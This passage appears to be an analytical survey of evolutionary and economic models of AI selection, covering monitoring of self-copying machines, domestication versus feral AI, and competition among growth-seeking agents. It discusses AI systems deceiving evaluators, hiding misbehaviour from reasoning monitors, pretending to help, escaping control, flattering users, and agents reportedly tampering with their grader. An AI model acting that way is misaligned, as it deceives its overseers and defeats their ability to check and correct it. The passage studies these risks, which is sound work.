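The best machine for people has h = 1, because it replaces itself and uses the rest of its resources to make goods. Suppose a copying error creates a few machines with h = 1.1. If they get the same electricity as the others, ten of them leave eleven successors, all with the same error. If a new machine sells for as much as the goods the firm could have sold instead, the firm loses nothing and has no reason to stop them.

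When buyers can tell exactly which software a machine has, prices can prevent this. If machines with h above 1 sell for nothing, a firm that owns one can't profit from building extra copies, so it gives the machine less electricity and the faulty software doesn't spread. Ely and Szentes prove that an efficient economy can be stable in this case. But if all machines sell at the same price, the faulty ones still spread, even when buyers can see the software.

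When buyers know nothing about the software, all machines get the same price and the same electricity, so any software with h above 1 spreads. The only stable outcome is that machines build only machines. In an invented example, M machines share 100 units of electricity and produce 400M/(M + 100) units of output. With 100 machines, output is 200. Replacing the machines takes 100 units, which leaves 100 for people, the most they can get. As selfish software spreads, there are more machines and less electricity for each. With 300 machines, output is 300, which is 50% more than before, but all of it goes to replacing machines and none is left for people.

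Ely and Szentes consider partial monitoring more realistic. Here, a buyer sees an estimate of how many machines the seller's machine built. The estimate has a random error of at most a, so a machine with h = 1 always gets a reading between 1 − a and 1 + a. A reading above 1 + a shows that the software is faulty. Even if people destroy all the new machines whenever this happens, faulty software still leaves an average of

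h × G(1 + a − h)

successors per machine, where G(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. At h = 1, this equals 1. If h is slightly higher, the number of copies rises in proportion to the excess, but the chance of detection rises more slowly at first, because errors close to the maximum are rare. There is therefore always some excess small enough to spread.

For example, suppose errors can reach 10% and become steadily less likely as they get larger. A machine that builds 3% too many copies gets caught 4.5% of the time and leaves about 0.98 successors, so its line dies out. One that builds 1% too many gets caught only 0.5% of the time and leaves about 1.005 successors. Ely and Szentes conclude that unless monitoring is perfect, the only stable outcome is that people get nothing.

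In Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen welcomed an earlier draft, writing that "we finally have a model of some of these claims". But he suggested allowing for rising costs, which might make it harder for machines to keep multiplying, and for the possibility that selfish machines grow at the expense of other machines rather than people. He also wanted people to have better options, such as contracts, than destroying the faulty machines they detect. Contracts wouldn't help in the model as it stands, because a machine with a fixed h can't respond to rewards, but they might help with AI agents that can change their behaviour to earn more.

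### How much depends on measurement

The result of Ely and Szentes's model holds only if large measurement errors are rarer than small ones. If every error up to 10% were equally likely and people destroyed every machine they caught, a machine that built 1% too many copies would get caught 5% of the time and leave about 0.96 successors. No excess, however small, would spread under those conditions. Most real measurements probably have fewer large errors than small ones, but the result still depends on how the errors are distributed as well as their size.

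Better monitoring can also greatly delay the spread of faulty software. In the example with rare large errors, faulty software that starts with 1% of the machines needs about 930 generations to reach half. Reducing the maximum error from 10% to 1% makes even the fastest-spreading fault take about a hundred times as long. At one generation a month, 930 generations would take over 77 years, but at one an hour they would take less than six weeks. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become very short, so a larger number of generations would do little to reassure him.

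Buyers in the model also judge each machine by a single reading. If they kept records, they could average the readings of 150 machines with the same ancestor, which would reduce a typical error from about 4% to about 0.3%. They could then easily spot a 1% excess long before the faulty software took over.

Monitoring can be even better for exact copies of real AI models. A company can keep a master copy of a model's weights and use a digital fingerprint to check that every other copy is identical, even if nobody understands how the model works. This protects against the copying errors in Ely and Szentes's model. But it doesn't help a company decide whether a new version is as well aligned as the old one, or whether an agent has picked up bad habits from its notes. In those cases the company has to judge behaviour, which is likely to be much less reliable.

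Selection then acts on the measurements. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models this by separating an AI's responses in alignment tests from its value in the real world. The test responses determine how much the AI contributes to the next generation. In Harris's model, too, deceiving human evaluators spreads if it adds to an AI's fitness. Penalties can make the problem worse. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite an experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

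### Who decides what spreads

The general theory of selection supports only part of Hendrycks's argument. An inherited trait that makes AIs spread faster will tend to become more common, unless changes between generations remove it. By his definition, selfish behaviour helps an AI spread, so we would expect selection to favour it. But helping people can also make an AI spread, if people decide what to copy and can recognise good work, and the theory doesn't determine which kind of behaviour will spread faster.

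Hendrycks expects competition to leave people with little control over this selection. Others expect people to keep more control. In *The Selfish Machine*, for instance, Boudry and Friederich reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian and that AI development may be more like the domestication of animals. Ely and Szentes's model shows that control over resources may not be enough. People in their economy can unplug any machine but still end up with nothing, because they can't tell which ones to unplug.

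Lo and Zhao's model shows how selection could favour helping people even when helping has a downside for the AI. AIs of the same type often share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable many of them at once. If people mainly restore the AIs that have helped them, helping makes an AI more likely to recover from such a fault.

Suppose a shared fault strikes once every ten periods. In the other nine, each selfish AI leaves two copies, while each AI that helps people leaves one. After the fault, people restore only the helpful AIs. An entirely selfish line doubles nine times and then disappears, while an entirely helpful line never grows. Over the ten periods, a line in which a fifth of the AIs help people in each period grows about fortyfold, more than any other mixture. If people restored all AIs equally, the entirely selfish line would grow most.

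This is a form of reciprocity between humans and AIs, which Hendrycks expects to fail once AIs no longer need people. Lo and Zhao's results partly support him. In their model, selection stops favouring alignment if AIs become capable enough to restore themselves, or if people are too bad at identifying which AIs helped. Even when selection favours some alignment, it may be too little for humans to survive.

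People may also stop checking which AIs have been helpful. Checking takes time and money, but those who leave it to others benefit just as much when AIs become more helpful. Lo and Zhao find that selection among humans can therefore eliminate the careful checkers, and the AIs then lose their reason to help.

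## The view that human choice decides which AIs spread

Boudry and Friederich, philosophers at the universities of Ghent and Groningen, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that this will make them selfish. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people decide which dogs reproduce and rarely breed from one that bites. They think AI development is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild, because people choose which AI systems to develop, release and keep running, and will usually try to weed out any that seem deceitful or power-seeking.

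If human choice decides which AIs spread, a company with 99% of the resources has little to fear from its own agents as long as it controls the copying and can tell which agents serve it. The agents multiply only because the company copies them, and it copies the ones that serve it best.

### How Darwinian is AI evolution?

Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and populations can meet them in very different ways. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith describes these differences with "Darwinian spaces", whose dimensions are features that make evolution more or less like the textbook case. These features include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how smoothly fitness changes when traits change a little, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they don't mutate, although some spread faster than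 others.

According to Boudry and Friederich, AI development also differs from the textbook case of natural selection. Animals inherit nearly all their traits from their parents, whereas AI developers borrow from competitors and from openly published models, so a system can have traits from several lineages. Developers can also make big changes at once or start from scratch. Most importantly, they have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and they choose among the results with a purpose in mind, unlike blind selection. Natural selection made animals selfish because those that looked after themselves left more offspring, but a breeder can reward unselfish behaviour.

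Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. In the broad sense, which includes dog breeding, AI certainly undergoes it. In the narrow sense, in which nobody does the choosing, it tends to produce selfish creatures. Showing that AI undergoes selection in the broad sense doesn't show that it will become selfish.

The word "selfish" causes a similar problem. The genes behind a cocker spaniel's floppy ears are selfish in the biologist's sense, because people find the ears irresistible and breed more spaniels instead of other dogs. But those genes give nobody a reason to worry. An AI that spreads because customers like its work could be selfish in the same harmless way.

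A domesticated AI, meaning one whose reproduction people control, can still be dangerous. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill. Those AIs could endanger everyone outside the army, and perhaps the army itself. The argument is therefore about whether the company's agents will stay loyal to the company, and it gives no reason to think they would beat a rival's agents bred for attack.

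### Do markets reward safety?

Hendrycks would reply that the company isn't free to choose, because it has to copy whatever is most competitive. Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, though critics had expected competition to wear down its standards. It is now one of the safest energy sources by deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents.

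Regulation contributed in both cases. Boudry and Friederich claim only that competition need not make a technology more dangerous if customers, regulators and courts all penalise accidents. They acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate, because a nuclear reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, whereas a general-purpose AI can cause harm in many ways that nobody has listed. But they see no reason why this would favour selfishness in particular, since an AI with many uses will also face many kinds of tests.

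Nobody fully understands how modern AI systems work, but Boudry and Friederich point out that the same was true of breeding for most of its history. Breeders knew nothing about DNA and sometimes got nasty surprises, such as poisonous potato varieties, but they still got much of what they wanted.

The comparison is fair but limited. A poisonous potato makes people ill and a plane crash makes the news, so people soon learn what to avoid. Not understanding how a system works matters less when its faults are easy to see. In Ely and Szentes's model, however, people lose everything to faults too small to detect.

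Hendrycks warns that an AI might also hide its faults to pass people's tests. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI would do this if it understood how people choose which systems to copy. But they find the objection close to circular, because the AI must already be selfish before it has anything to hide. For natural selection to explain the selfishness, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this. They don't rule out a disaster caused by a deceptive AI, but they wouldn't attribute it to natural selection.

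### AIs that reproduce without supervision

Domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates go feral and are again subject to blind selection. Boudry and Friederich accept that the same could happen to AI. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing power and money over many generations, they would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. People could release such systems by mistake or set up such a contest deliberately. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagines an army trying to breed the ultimate soldier by having millions of robots in a walled park fight for control of the factory that builds their offspring.

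Boudry and Friederich expect that even if AIs escaped human control, very capable ones would plan their own evolution. They ask why a superintelligence would submit to a process as clumsy as blind evolution. Such planning would be little comfort to the people who lost control, because the AIs may plan for their own ends.

In a 2026 *PNAS* paper on evolvable AI, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises by itself in an open environment. Boudry replied in May 2026 in the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and welcomed the distinction as close to his own.

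The two sides agree on most of the theory. Both think that the effects of selection depend on who controls reproduction, and that people debating AI risk pay too little attention to evolution and too much to the moment when AI matches human intelligence. A virus can be dangerous without intelligence, and Müller and his co-authors warn that evolvable AI could become a threat long before it reaches the human level. The two sides disagree about how close the danger is, because Boudry thinks the world is further from an ecosystem scenario than Müller and his co-authors suggest.

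That is a disagreement about facts, and the facts may not fully support either side. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months later, people apparently still controlled the copying of the agents' weights, but not the copying of the notes that shaped their behaviour.

### Does an AI have any reason to want power?

Many writers expect AI to seek power even without natural selection. An agent can achieve nearly any goal more easily if it survives and has plenty of resources, so a capable AI might pursue survival and resources as a means to its other goals. This argument, known as instrumental convergence, is outside the scope of Boudry and Friederich's paper. If it is right, people could control every act of copying and still end up with AIs that seek power.

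Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects this view, at least for language models. The paper first explains why living things have goals. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, and evolution eliminated those that didn't try hard enough. The survivors inherited shortcuts that help them avoid dangers before they are killed. For example, because an animal spits out bitter berries, its lineage can avoid poisonous ones without members having to die from eating them.

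A language model doesn't maintain itself in this way. It produces text for others, and its goals come from their prompts. Heylighen concludes that it has no drive of its own to survive, dominate or compete for resources. It does absorb human values from the text it learns from, so the real challenge is to make sure it applies the ethical ones intelligently. Heylighen also argues that no physical computer could work out the best way to pursue a single fixed goal in the real world, because there are too many possibilities. An intelligent system needs values to judge what is relevant, so the single-minded paperclip maker is impossible.

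Both parts of this argument have limits. Human writing is full of people who want to survive and get ahead, and a model that learns values from it could learn to want the same. An AI also doesn't need to find the best possible plan to notice that being switched off would interrupt its task. If organisms have a drive to survive because those without one disappeared, AIs could acquire one the same way once their survival depended on their own efforts. Heylighen's reasoning applies best to AIs that people keep running, which Boudry and Friederich call domesticated.

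Domestication may cause the different problem of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Breeders who liked floppy ears selected for them, and users who copy the AIs they enjoy talking to may select for flattery in the same way. Sycophancy doesn't require a desire for power. Lo and Zhao mention it as one sign that rewarding what people can measure may not produce what they intend. A company whose agents all flattered their users would have kept its 99%, but the agents wouldn't be aligned in the sense that matters to the company.

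### When AIs design their successors

In Harris's mathematical model, AIs design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each design receives. The people are like animal breeders, who choose which animals mate but can't choose the exact offspring.

The possible designs form a tree with the first program at the root. Branches lead from each program to every successor it might propose, each with a certain probability. These probabilities depend only on how the program runs, and people don't choose them. The branches all point forwards, so no line returns to an earlier design, whereas genetic mutations are mostly small and reversible. The tree is also vast. Harris calculates that the number of programs that fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, although nearly all of these programs would crash or do nothing.

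People can choose only among the designs they are offered, and the design that performs best today may have less successful successors than its rivals. Suppose that program P gets three copies and program Q gets two, but each of P's successors gets one copy and each of Q's gets two. After one generation P's line is ahead by 3 to 2, but after three generations Q's line is ahead by 8 to 3. Someone who judged the two programs only by their own performance would have chosen P.

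Keeping old designs offers some protection. Harris considers a rule under which every program has at least a fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest level that any line can reach. Developers could do something similar by keeping copies of every good version running. But this protects only what people reward. It also isn't enough if one badly misaligned program could cause a catastrophe, because a population with high average fitness can still contain one.

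Suppose people judge the AIs, and some AIs are good at misleading them. Harris assumes that deception adds to the copies an AI gets through real capability, and that AIs pass on the two traits independently. For example, capability might give an AI up to 2 copies per generation and deception up to 0.2 more. An AI can then reach the highest possible total, 2.2, only with the most of both traits. Since average fitness converges to the highest total, capability and deception must both rise to their maximum. If the most capable AIs include a few deceivers, the deceivers grow 10% faster per generation than the honest ones, so they could go from 1% of the population to a majority in 49 generations.

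This undermines Boudry and Friederich's charge that the deception objection is circular. An AI in Harris's model doesn't need a selfish motive to deceive, because any design that happens to mislead its judges, perhaps by sounding more certain than it should, gets more copies. Their other reply still stands, because Harris's judges never change their methods, whereas real developers can learn from their mistakes. If getting caught loses an AI more copies than deception gains it, honest AIs will do better than clumsy deceivers, but they may still lose to deceivers that rarely get caught.

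Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. Selection would then no longer favour misleading people in particular, but AIs might still exploit flaws in the tasks. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Lo and Zhao, the agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Relying on fixed tasks would also prevent people from rejecting an AI, as a breeder can reject an animal, for reasons they never thought to write down.

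Harris's model is deliberately simple. Its AIs can't communicate, combine two designs or adapt to the way people behave. Some of these omissions make the model too pessimistic about human choice and others make it too optimistic, so it is better evidence of how deception could spread than of how likely it is to do so.

### Help after a shared failure

People also influence which AIs spread when they decide which ones to restore after a shared failure, as in Lo and Zhao's model. If people always recognise the AIs that have helped them, and AIs can't restore themselves, selection favours a population in which the share of AIs that help people is

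p/c

up to a maximum of 1. Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, and c is the fraction of its resources that an AI gives up by helping. With the numbers in the earlier example, this is 0.1/0.5, or a fifth.

If failures instead come once in twenty generations and helping takes only a tenth of an AI's resources, the best share is 0.05/0.10, or half. To see why, suppose there is one AI of each type, and that in a normal generation a selfish AI leaves 2 copies and a helpful one leaves 1.8. After 19 normal generations a failure occurs, and people restore one copy of each helpful AI and no selfish ones.

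| Share of AIs that help people | Copies before the failure | Copies after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 524,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 433,000 | 43,000 |
| 50% | 198,000 | 99,000 |
| All | 71,000 | 71,000 |

The half-helpful type does best because it gives up only as much as it needs to protect itself against failure. Types with a better mixture leave more copies, even if the AIs don't understand why.

This works only if people are fairly accurate. If they restore 90% of the helpful AIs and mistakenly restore 10% of the selfish ones, the favoured share falls from 50% to about 38%. If they are right only 74% of the time, selection no longer favours any helpfulness, because selfish AIs are restored often enough without helping.

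Self-repair has a similar effect. If people are perfectly accurate, the favoured share falls to zero once AIs can restore about 53% as many copies by themselves as people restore for them. The change can also be sudden. In the example, an AI that gives up a tenth of its resources to help people gets one restored copy in return, or ten copies per unit of resources. If it could restore more than ten copies per unit by repairing itself, Lo and Zhao's model predicts that selection would replace helpfulness with self-repair entirely. Even without better technology, a growing AI population could reach the same point, because people would have less help to give each AI.

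These results support Boudry and Friederich as long as AIs depend on people. People could do much better than 50% if they also rewarded helpful AIs in normal times. Once the extra reward makes up for what AIs lose by helping, selection favours AIs that always help. Dependence can also protect people when alignment fails. In this model, AIs that can't repair themselves at all can't drive people to extinction, because fewer people would mean fewer repairs and the AIs would decline too.

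### When penalties reward pretending

A breeder can also punish bad behaviour. Lo and Zhao consider a penalty that cuts the number of copies left by any AI that people judge to be selfish. People misjudge 10% of AIs. Helping people uses 10% of an AI's resources, pretending to help uses 15%, and escaping human control uses 20%. AIs that pretend or escape always avoid the penalty. The table shows how many copies each type leaves, where 1 is the number that a selfish AI would leave without any penalty.

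| Penalty | Selfish | Helpful | Pretends to help | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

With a penalty of 10%, selfish AIs still do better than helpful ones. At 30%, helpful AIs do best. At 90%, AIs that pretend to help do better than those that actually help, because people sometimes punish helpful AIs by mistake and the penalty is now severe. Helpful AIs do best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

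Better judgement would widen this range. If people misjudged only 5% of AIs, helpful ones would still win under a penalty of 100%, though only by 0.855 to 0.85. But the result also depends on pretending taking more resources than helping. If pretending used up 8% of an AI's resources instead of 15%, it would beat helping at every penalty. Developers therefore need to make their tests hard to fool, because harsher punishment can't make up for a weak test.

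Alignment that people enforce in this way may not outlast the enforcement. Suppose that people lose control over copying and then help all AIs equally, while helping people uses 5% of an AI's resources. After 50 generations, the ratio of fully helpful AIs to selfish ones would have fallen by about 92%. Centuries of breeding don't keep a feral population tame if tameness no longer helps its members survive and reproduce, and AI generations could be much shorter than dog generations.

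### Can competing providers serve users better than any one of them?

So far people have had to recognise good AIs. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show that competition can sometimes help users even when no good AI is available. In their model, several providers offer AIs that advise a user, and each provider has its own interests. The user's interests must lie approximately within the range that the providers' interests span. More precisely, there must be weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none of them negative and adding up to no more than 1, and a constant k, such that

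w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + k ≈ u

for every action the user might take and every state of the world. Here U₁ is how much the first provider values the outcome, U₂ how much the second does, and u is its value to the user.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each AI gives weight to the patient's welfare but also favours its sponsor's drug. In the invented numbers below, each AI adds 0.4 to the value of its sponsor's drug.

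| Drug | Benefit to patient | Value to X's AI | Value to Y's AI | Average of the AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

X's AI prefers the worse drug. But the average of the two AIs is exactly 0.2 above the patient's benefit for both drugs, so it ranks them correctly. The condition holds with weights of one half and k = −0.2.

Instead of calculating this average, the doctor can test all the AIs and use only the one that gives the best results. If every AI gave worse advice than a perfectly aligned one, better advice would raise the doctor's utility. Since that utility is a weighted sum of the providers' utilities, at least one provider would gain too, and it could win the doctor's business by offering the better advice. The market therefore can't settle on bad advice. Collina and colleagues prove that the user does nearly as well as with a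 perfectly aligned AI whenever no provider can gain by changing its strategy alone.

They prove two similar results for a user who consults every AI before each decision, but both need further assumptions. For the first, a perfectly aligned AI must be able to teach the user which action is best. For the second, an aligned AI must be able to teach the user roughly how good each option is, and the user must report their beliefs honestly and must usually, but not always, pick the better option.

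Collina and colleagues also tested whether the condition is realistic. They wrote a prompt to represent a person's ethical views, had a language model rephrase it 100 times to create imperfect copies, and compared their judgements on 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted mixture of the copies matched the original much better than any single copy. They found the same with film ratings and opinion polls, where a mixture of language models matched people's answers better than any one model. These results show that differing errors can cancel out. The rephrased prompts probably make this cancelling look easier to achieve than it is, since they were all attempts to say the same thing, whereas real providers may share commercial interests.

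The main weakness of the approach is that providers can share interests. If every provider gains when people rely on AI more than is good for them, no weighting removes that bias. Gaps in the market also weaken the approach. Suppose a third drug has no sponsor and a benefit of 0.6. Both AIs value it at 0.6, so their average ranks it below drug Y, even though Y is worse for the patient. The condition then holds only roughly, and the guarantee is weaker.

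The theorem also doesn't cover providers that collude, since it assumes each one acts alone. It protects the user but not other people whom the user's decisions might harm, so a criminal could benefit from competition as much as a doctor. And it applies to advice that a person can accept or reject, so it doesn't cover an agent that spends money or copies itself without asking for approval.

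## The view that competition itself has to be restricted

The doctor who consults several drug companies' AIs benefits from their rivalry because each company wants the doctor's business. People with no money to spend don't have this protection. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how those who care about more than growth could lose their share of the world's wealth without any AI malfunctioning. He imagines digital minds that can copy themselves. Some spend part of their resources on things they value for their own sake, such as art, friendship and play, but others spend only on what helps them multiply, so they grow faster and eventually own nearly everything.

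Bostrom doubts that the activities people value would be useful enough to survive. Humour and art may have helped our ancestors show off their abilities to mates and allies, but digital minds could demonstrate theirs with fewer resources. In a bleaker scenario, minds replace more and more of their own parts with efficient standard modules, until the economy is rich and technologically advanced but nobody in it is conscious.

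His remedy is a singleton, a single decision-making order at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own rule. It could be a world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that nearly everyone shares and enforces. A singleton could leave competition in place and change what it rewards. Suppose the pure growers' resources increase by 5% a year, while the others spend 20% of their returns on what they value and grow at 4%. A 20% tax on the growers' returns would remove their advantage. One country couldn't do this alone, because growers elsewhere would still grow at 5%.

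### Labour, values and the things people value

In his talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI at almost any job, but that this leaves open whether human values can compete. He distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' care directs it, and the children are what the parents value.

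AI systems could similarly earn money and fight wars on people's behalf, then give them the proceeds to spend as they liked. The staff of the company with 99% of the resources could be very bad at their jobs and still keep their share, as long as their agents competed as hard as the rival's.

Carlsmith finds this picture strange and doubts parts of it, but he accepts it for the sake of argument. He also assumes that an AI can be pointed at good values without difficulty. This lets him isolate a further problem, which is that the content of those values might put their holders at a disadvantage. The values include beauty, leisure, concern for the weak and the prevention of suffering, and he assumes that a good future needs powerful agents who care about them.

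An audience member objected that markets reward AIs for giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets satisfy preferences in proportion to the money behind them. An AI that wanted staples and another that wanted paperclips could trade profitably and build new factories in an economy that contained nothing people care about.

### Races that everyone regrets

Some competition leaves all the participants worse off than an available alternative would. In an arms race, for example, two countries build huge arsenals because each fears the other, though both would rather have small ones and spend the savings elsewhere. Carlsmith thinks agreement can solve such problems in principle, since nobody wants the waste, and he hopes better technology will make agreements easier to reach and keep.

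His main example comes from the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a race to colonise space. Colonists land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds", which are craft that can found new colonies at other stars. Whoever lands first owns the star, because nobody can enforce a claim to an empty one. The colonists differ in their values, and each colony chooses its own strategy. After enough generations, the colonies at the front are those that spread at the highest speed they can sustain, because slower ones have fallen behind.

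At this speed, only one seed from each colony survives, on average, to found another. If two survived, the colonists could grow a little less and travel a little faster, and those who did so would become the new front. A colony might therefore turn a star's resources into a million seeds and lose all but one. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind would also rather catch up than build a lasting civilisation, if they keep their ancestors' values.

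If all the colonists wanted to live well at the stars they reached, they could agree in advance to divide the stars and travel more slowly, but the agreement would be hard to enforce. In a 1998 reply to Wei Dai, Hanson pointed out that slower travel lets cheats get ahead, and that the resources needed to catch them grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

Waiting also makes agreement harder to reach. In Hanson's model, selection at the front favours colonists who value whatever keeps them there. Their ancestors may have joined the race reluctantly, only for fear of losing, but later colonists may not share that reluctance and may reject a bargain that everyone would have accepted at the start.

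### Values that want only growth

Carlsmith thinks the harder problem is this second situation, in which one side's values are themselves an advantage. His main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

An AI that wants paperclips differs from a locust because it needs resources for something other than expansion. If it burned a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, it would lose the paperclips it could have made there, so it and its human competitors would both gain from an agreement to stop burning resources this way. Nobody can offer a locust a better deal, because it loses nothing by burning the galaxy. It also wouldn't agree to limit weapons, since it would willingly turn everything it has into more of them. People could match its strategy only by destroying what they wanted the resources for, so the strategy-stealing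 assumption fails.

No such agent exists today, and Carlsmith admits that choosing the competitor whose values best suit his argument is "a little cheat-sy". He still expects some pressure toward agents of this kind. Money and power are useful for almost any purpose, and an agent that starts to value them for their own sake may gain a slight edge over one that wants to use them for something else. An AI whose only instruction is to increase a firm's market share would already partly resemble such an agent.

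Competition spread farming even though most people would probably not have chosen it. Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, discusses this case in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more diseases, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming. But farmers still valued things other than expansion, and their descendants eventually became much better off. The case shows that competition can override what people want, but not that it goes on to remove everything they value.

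Carlsmith is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and defeat rivals. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, many of them would be conscious. Their world might be as varied as an ecosystem, with the mixture of good and bad that people see in nature today. But he thinks a world of unlimited competition could plausibly be so bad that nobody should simply let it happen.

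### Other handicaps

Rivals less extreme than locusts can also benefit from having different values. The most familiar handicap is a moral constraint, such as the rule that Hendrycks's sales agent must never break the law. Even without strict rules, people may object to the most effective strategy if it involves exploitation or tyranny, for example. Carlsmith points out that the success of liberal democracies, which many find reassuring, covers about a century and only a few of the possible political systems. People might hate living under a more competitive system.

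The company also has to protect people. An engineered disease could kill its staff and customers while leaving every AI unharmed, so a rival that needs no humans can make a threat that the company can't return. Defences against disease use resources that the rival can put into growth.

An agent that takes time to check whether its plan would cause suffering may lose to one that never considers the question, even if the second agent would have been horrified by the answer. One reader of the talk worries that in a race to launch space probes, people who wanted to think first could arrive too late.

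Agents who care about the future also have to make sure that their successors share their values, which is a handicap against agents that don't care what their successors want. This handicap may be small for AI systems. Assadi notes that they don't have to age or die, that error correction could preserve a complex set of values indefinitely, and that people might reset a system whose goals had drifted. But resetting an AI would also erase what it had learned, so the handicap is probably larger for systems that have to keep learning.

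Finally, some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others. If people are more easily converted by an appealing falsehood than by a complicated truth, a movement that tells only the truth will grow more slowly.

A member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that agents with bad values may also be unwilling to do certain things. Carlsmith agreed, and added that a rival might have vulnerable humans of its own to protect. Good agents are therefore handicapped only relative to particular rivals. Carlsmith claims that some possible rivals will probably lack the handicaps that good agents have, but how much this matters depends on which rivals actually appear.

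It also depends on how long competition lasts. If these handicaps together gave the rival a growth advantage of 0.001 a month, the rival would take about 380 years to go from 1% of the resources to half. That is too slow to worry most companies, but Carlsmith is concerned with the very long term, and over thousands of years this advantage would be decisive if nothing reversed it.

### Would growth-seekers win in space?

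Carl Shulman, another writer on the long-term future, argued in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) that locusts would have almost no advantage over "Eudaimonians", who want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives. The Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies and only then start creating happy lives. Until then, their probes need to carry only a few extra instructions, which Shulman suggests might slow a probe by a trillionth, leaving it a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years.

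A small enough difference in speed doesn't matter, because the universe is expanding and most galaxies are already out of reach. Suppose the Eudaimonians have a head start of ten light-years. Locusts that are faster by a trillionth would overtake them after ten trillion light-years, but Shulman puts the reachable galaxies within a few billion light-years. But if burning galaxies made the locusts 1% faster, as in Carlsmith's example, they would overtake the Eudaimonians after a thousand light-years.

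Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians would also burn resources whenever the extra speed won them more than it used up. This would make sense early on, when a faster probe could lead to many new colonies, but not near the end, when there was little left to claim. The locusts' only advantage would come from burning resources when it wasn't worthwhile for anyone else. The locusts would still keep whatever they reached first, and Shulman accepts that an even split could be half as good as a universe settled by Eudaimonians alone.

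Hanson, commenting on the post, agreed that patient colonists could compete in this way but said that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. The amount of selection also depends on the number of generations. According to *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, Hanson's colonists make short journeys and go through many generations, while probes sent over very long distances would go through few. The paper adds that competition among the settlers might still change their strategies.

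The plan also fails if the Eudaimonians can't defend what they have claimed. One reader of the online transcript of Carlsmith's talk thinks they probably could, with about an 80% chance that space favours defence. Stars are far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever arrived first could protect a star with a small part of its resources, unless an attacker used far more. By this estimate, leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value on average, since they would take nearly everything in the other 20% of cases.

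The estimate is a personal judgement, and it leaves out what locusts would gain when defence is strong. If they claimed a tenth of the stars before anyone else arrived, strong defences would help them keep that tenth, raising the average loss from 20% to 28%. Forethought, a research organisation, notes in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* that whoever held star systems at the start could keep them indefinitely if defence were strong. Defence protects the first owners whatever their values, and nobody could easily stop cruelty inside a well-defended system.

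The same reader also thinks the most efficient structures in space might be huge and unable to dodge attacks, so their owners would have to choose between efficiency and safety. An attacker might also be able to destroy stars or trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. The reader thinks there is about a 40% chance that some agent in our universe could cause vacuum decay. It would win nobody any resources, so it doesn't count as a successful attack in the 80% estimate. But if it is possible, even a tiny group could threaten everyone, and people would need to police all of settled space however strong their other defences were.

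### What people would have to forbid

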